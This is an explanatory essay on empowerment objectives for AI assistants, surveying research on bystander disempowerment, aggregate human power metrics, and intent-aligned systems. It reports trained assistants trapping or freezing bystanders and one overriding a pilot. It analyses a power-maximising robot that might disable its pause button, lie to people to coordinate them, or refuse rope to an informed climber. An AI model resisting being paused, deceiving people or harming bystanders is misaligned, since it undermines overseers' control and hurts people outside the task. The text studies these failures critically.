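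In 2017, Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani explored this idea as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Computing a person's empowerment exactly is too slow except in small worlds, so later researchers looked for substitutes. Yuqing Du and co-authors (2020) ran many simulations of a person acting at random and measured how widely the end states varied. Vivek Myers and co-authors (2024) trained a neural network to estimate the link between a person's actions and later states. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) extended the approach to language models, with the aim of building assistants that step aside when a person has an important decision to make.

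Tim Franzmeyer and co-authors used a simpler measure, the number of states another agent can reach. Their assistant learned to open a door for its partner and then get out of the way, without knowing what the partner wanted. With a shorter planning horizon, it blocked a tunnel that led to a large reward, because entering the tunnel would have reduced the partner's options for a while.

Du and co-authors found a similar problem in a game where a pilot tries to land a spacecraft with help from a computer. The computer's reward combined success at the task with the pilot's empowerment. At some settings the computer made landing easier, but when empowerment counted for too much, it overrode the pilot and kept the craft hovering, because a craft can move in more directions in the air than on the ground.

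### A blocked corridor

These experiments involved one person and one assistant, but a hospital robot that helps a nurse also shares the corridors with patients and porters. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how an assistant affects such bystanders, using small grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant rewarded only for the user's control. The user and the bystander each earned a reward for reaching a goal, and neither's success reduced the other's.

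They define bystander disempowerment by comparison with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random:

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

Here $J_B$ is the bystander's expected empowerment over time, $\pi_A$ is the assistant's policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy. If $D_B$ is positive, the assistant has disempowered the bystander.

In one grid, the user starts in a corner, blocked in by a box and the assistant, and the bystander needs to pass through a corridor one cell wide. The assistant learns to push the box into the corridor, which frees the user but traps the bystander, and it never pulls the box back. Yang and colleagues point out that the assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside.

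Some invented numbers show why the reward doesn't prevent this. Suppose that a trapped person can reach 2 cells and a free one can reach 16:

| Assistant's action | User's control | Bystander's control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 1 bit | 4 bits | 5 bits |
| Step aside | 4 bits | 4 bits | 8 bits |
| Push the box into the corridor | 4 bits | 1 bit | 5 bits |

An assistant rewarded only for the user's control is indifferent between the last two actions. Closing the corridor becomes the better choice if it helps the user even slightly, for example by keeping the bystander out of the way.

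In another grid, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four time steps, and it did so more often as training went on, although it had not been given a goal of harming the bystander. The results were similar when the researchers replaced empowerment with three other measures, including those from Du and Franzmeyer.

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when an assistant must disempower the bystander. It concerns trade-offs, which are actions that raise the user's control but lower the bystander's. An assistant disempowers the bystander if it makes more trade-offs than the reference assistant, and if the extra ones reduce the bystander's control by more than everything else it does differently could restore. For example, if it makes two extra trade-offs that each reduce the bystander's control by 0.5 bits, and its other actions restore at most 0.6 bits, the bystander must lose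 at least 0.4 bits. The theorem is close to simple arithmetic, because it assumes that the assistant makes these trade-offs. The experiments provide the evidence that trained assistants do make them.

In randomly generated layouts, assistants that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of cases, depending on conditions. An assistant that inferred the user's goal instead had the highest rate, 96%. The problem therefore seems to come from serving one person and ignoring everyone else, whatever the assistant tries to do for that person.

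These percentages don't predict how often real assistants would harm bystanders. The layout generator always started the user in a spot where boxes could trap them, and Yang and colleagues say that disempowerment requires a bottleneck. The simulated people also planned their routes by fixed rules, so the bystander could not complain to the assistant or ask the user to stop it.

### Counting the bystander too

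One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues expected this to work only partly, and tested it on 110 versions of the corridor grid with the key and goals in different places. An assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. With the joint reward, the assistant increased the bystander's control in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest.

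Across the 106 layouts, the user's reward was significantly lower than with the assistant that served only the user, while the bystander's was higher. In at least one layout, though, both people did better than with an assistant that acted at random. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant that gives up some of its user's reward to protect others may be better aligned with society's values, but its owner may disagree.

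An assistant that maximises the simple sum of people's control can also sacrifice someone. If one choice leaves two people with 6 bits and 0 bits, and another leaves them with 2 bits each, the assistant would choose the first because its total is 6 rather than 4. The assistant would also need to know what every bystander is able to do, which is difficult even in a corridor and more difficult in a city.

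### Aggregate human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective that covers a whole population and protects those with the least power. They start with the goals a person might have and ask how likely the person would be to achieve each one. If $p_{h,g}$ is the chance that person $h$ would achieve goal $g$ if they pursued it, that person's power in bits is

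$$W_h = \log_2 \sum_g p_{h,g}^{\,2}$$

Someone who can achieve either of two goals for certain has one bit of power. Someone with a 50% chance of achieving whichever of four goals they choose has $\log_2(4 \cdot \tfrac14)$, or zero bits, because the measure squares each chance before adding them. Squaring gives the robot a reason to make people's results more reliable, not just to give them more goals to try.

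The measure also takes account of mistakes. Suppose a person picks the option they intended 60% of the time from a menu of 6, but only 28% of the time from a menu of 20. By this measure, the shorter menu gives them about 1.1 bits of power and the longer one about 0.6. A robot that maximised the measure would therefore offer the shorter menu, whereas one that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer as many options as possible.

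The robot then combines everyone's power at each moment into a single score:

$$U = -\Big(\sum_h 2^{-W_h}\Big)^{\eta}, \qquad \eta > 1$$

Each person adds to a penalty, and they add less the more power they have. In the two-person example, the sum in brackets is about 1.02 if they have 6 bits and 0 bits, but only 0.5 if they have 2 bits each, so the robot chooses the equal outcome. If someone has only one bit left, the robot can't justify taking it by giving more power to anyone who already has at least one bit. The exponent $\eta$ discourages the robot from letting people's power collapse now in return for more power later.

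The robot maximises the expected total of these scores over time, with later scores counting for less. It maximises "softly", usually choosing better actions but not always the best one. Heitzig and Potham intend soft maximisation to limit the damage if their measure leaves out something important about power.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a similar objective from a list of requirements. One is that shifting power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one must improve the score, as long as the shift doesn't reverse their positions. Another is that adding an all-powerful person to the population must leave the score unchanged, so that a robot can't make up for others' weakness by creating a dictator.

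In analyses of small model situations, a robot that maximises people's control generally follows social norms and commits to responding predictably to people's instructions, because people can achieve more when they know what the robot will do. It sometimes asks for confirmation before obeying. In one case where people made mistakes 10% of the time, it asked twice.

The 2025 paper's only experiment is much simpler. A person is stuck behind a locked door in a small grid world, and the robot doesn't know where they want to go. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way. With only one person in the grid, the experiment doesn't test the protection against inequality.

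### What the robot must know about people

The robot doesn't need to know anyone's actual goals, but it needs a list of possible ones. The list must cover every way events could turn out, and every goal on it counts equally, so breathing clean air counts no more than having a blue teapot. If the list has ten goals for teapots of different colours and one for clean air, the robot might give more weight to teapots than to clean air. Someone has to decide how finely to divide the goals, which requires some of the value judgements the method was supposed to avoid.

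Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the list of possible goals from what language models have learned about human goals in general, instead of collecting data about each individual. This would protect privacy and make a mistake about one person's wishes less likely to distort the objective. But the list could omit goals that people rarely write about.

The robot also needs a model of how people behave when they pursue a goal, including their habits, their mistakes and their expectations of each other. If it underestimates people, it will offer them too few options and ask for confirmation too often. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", in which flawed training gives the robot a convenient but inaccurate model of the world. If the robot wrongly predicts that people can use its help, it will count that help as an increase in their power.

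The objective can reward manipulation even when the agent has a good model. Suppose ten neighbours will each help repair a bridge only if they expect most of the others to help, and none of them expects this. A robot could increase everyone's power by falsely telling each neighbour that the others have agreed. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this kind of incentive, which arises when people could achieve less if their beliefs about each other were true. They suggest penalising any gap between how people expect others to behave and how others are likely to behave. That would address lies about other people, but not lies about anything else.

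Such a robot may also disable its off switch. If it considers itself useful, it will generally leave its pause button working but disable a button that destroys it, because destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. If it considers itself very useful, it may disable the pause button as well. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether to call this behaviour undesirable, because it occurs only when it increases total human power. In practice, it occurs when the robot believes it will increase that power, and people would want to be able to pause a robot that overestimates its own usefulness.

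### Why options are not welfare

People value many things besides control. Two patients may have the same options even though one is in constant pain. People also use up options to get what they want, as when they spend savings on a holiday. An assistant that maximised only its user's control would favour saving the money.

Some advocates accept this and suggest using empowerment only for the long term, while the assistant learns people's short-term wishes in the usual way. But the assistant would again have to know what people want, and someone would have to decide where the long term begins. The spacecraft hovers if the horizon is too short, and the savings stay in the bank if it is too long. Advocates reply that a craft with limited fuel has to land eventually, so an assistant that looked further ahead would help it land. This is a good answer for the spacecraft, because landing safely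 preserves later options, but not for the holiday.

Critics also fear that such an agent would try to make people want power for its own sake. Advocates answer that an agent can measure what people are able to do without considering what they want, so it gains nothing by changing their wants. This is true of people's control at a single moment, but their wants affect how much control they have later. If the assistant persuades its user that holidays are pointless, the user will spend less and have more options next year. A causal path therefore runs from the assistant through the user's wants to the assistant's reward, as it did for the news recommender.

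Another objection is that empowerment includes control that people can't use. If a machine scrambled whatever a person typed and used the result to set the world's weather, the person's choices would determine an enormous range of outcomes. Their empowerment would be very high, but they could never choose to have a sunny day. Heitzig and Potham's measure handles this case better because it counts only goals that the person could achieve by trying.

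### When people choose to give up control

Some valuable choices close off other options. People marry, take religious vows or chain themselves to trees in protest, and a promise would be worth little if it left every option open. An agent that always maximised its user's control would discourage all of these choices.

Heitzig and Potham's partial reply is that when someone orders the robot to do something irreversible, it asks for confirmation, which keeps the choice open a little longer. But it eventually obeys, because otherwise the person would not really have had that option. By the same reasoning, the robot would be cautious about vows and marriages but would not obstruct them.

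The reply is less convincing when a choice threatens the person's future power. In their analysis, the robot gives people something they could use to harm themselves only if it thinks they probably won't. It might therefore refuse to supply rope to a climber who understands the risks of a dangerous mountain. Assisted dying is a harder case still, because death ends all control. Some advocates of the objective think preventing suicide counts in its favour, because most people who want to die would rather be free of their suffering. That argument doesn't apply to a terminally ill patient whose suffering nobody can relieve, and several countries allow such patients to choose assisted dying.

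### Doing what people ask

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that building systems to do what people ask, instead of to maximise people's control, can also leave people with less control, even if the system is truthful and has no hidden goals. They define agency as having several worthwhile goals to choose from and being able to achieve them. They argue that people's intentions can't protect agency, because an AI system can influence those intentions, and that the feeling of being in control can't protect it either, because people can have that feeling when something else is causing the outcome.

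The researchers illustrate this with a simulated person who makes 10,000 choices among four options that are equally rewarding on average. The value of each option to the person drifts up and down at random. Without an AI system, the person keeps choosing all four at similar rates. The researchers then add a system that recommends whichever option it estimates the person values most, and each recommendation slightly raises that option's value. These increases are only 1/200 the size of the random changes, but the person ends up choosing one option almost exclusively.

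Such small nudges can matter because they always push in the same direction. If each random change moves a value up or down by 1, the changes mostly cancel out and typically add up to about 100 after 10,000 steps. A nudge of 1/200 at each step, always favouring the same option, adds 50 over the same period. The effect was weaker when the system knew only the person's original values. The options survived when the researchers limited how far the system could change their values.

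The simulation assumes that recommendations change what people value, so it can't show how strongly real recommendations do so. It is also debatable whether the person has lost anything, since all four options are still available and they are choosing the one they now value most. If the options lead to different outcomes, the person's empowerment is 2 bits throughout. Their effective empowerment, which depends on what they actually do, falls from 2 bits to almost zero. An assistant that maximised ordinary human empowerment would therefore not detect the change. One that maximised effective empowerment would detect it, but would also treat happily ordering the same breakfast every day as a problem.

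Mitelut and colleagues conclude that an AI system should have a separate objective for preserving agency, with an extra penalty for any goal that becomes less valuable or harder to achieve. The penalty could be so large that no economic gain would make up for the loss. They expect the necessary forecasts to require a great deal of computation, so they suggest a practical first step of checking a system's proposed actions against established human rights. This check would catch an assistant that locks a porter in a corridor, but probably not one that slowly narrows someone's interests.

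### Losing control without a manipulator

People could also lose control without any agent trying to influence them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and co-authors argue that the economy, culture and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's participation. Companies need workers and governments need taxpayers, which gives both a reason to keep people reasonably content. As AI systems take over more of the work, that reason weakens. People can still vote and choose what to buy, but this control may weaken too. Losses in one area can add to losses in another, since economic power shapes politics and culture. Kulveit and co-authors think the loss of control could eventually become irreversible.

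Every step could be voluntary and even sensible. A company that replaces its accountants with software gets cheaper accounts, and the software deceives nobody. Yang and colleagues connect this to their bystanders, because an assistant can add to the process while helping its own user. Checking the assistants one by one might not reveal the problem. The software at each of 100 companies might reduce a worker's control by only 0.02 bits. Each loss looks negligible, but if the losses add up, the worker loses 2 bits, which is equivalent to going from four options to one.

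One reply is that people can lose work without losing control. Someone who hands tedious tasks to software may have more time and money for other goals, as people did after earlier inventions. This depends on who receives the savings. When a company replaces its accountants with software, its owners gain options, while the accountants lose their wages and their ability to pressure the company by striking.

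Another reply is that voters would notice the change and pass laws to reverse it. This may well work if they act early. But according to the argument, people's influence over governments would also decline, so the longer they waited, the less they could rely on new laws.

Heitzig and Potham's objective is meant to cover such losses, because it counts everyone's power over the long term and gives the most weight to those with the least. An accounting program with this objective would have to predict how its work affects employment and politics over many years, and sometimes serve its owner less well for the sake of people the owner has never met. In the corridor experiments, users got less reward from an assistant that also looked after bystanders, so companies that are free to choose would have a reason to buy one that looks after only its users.
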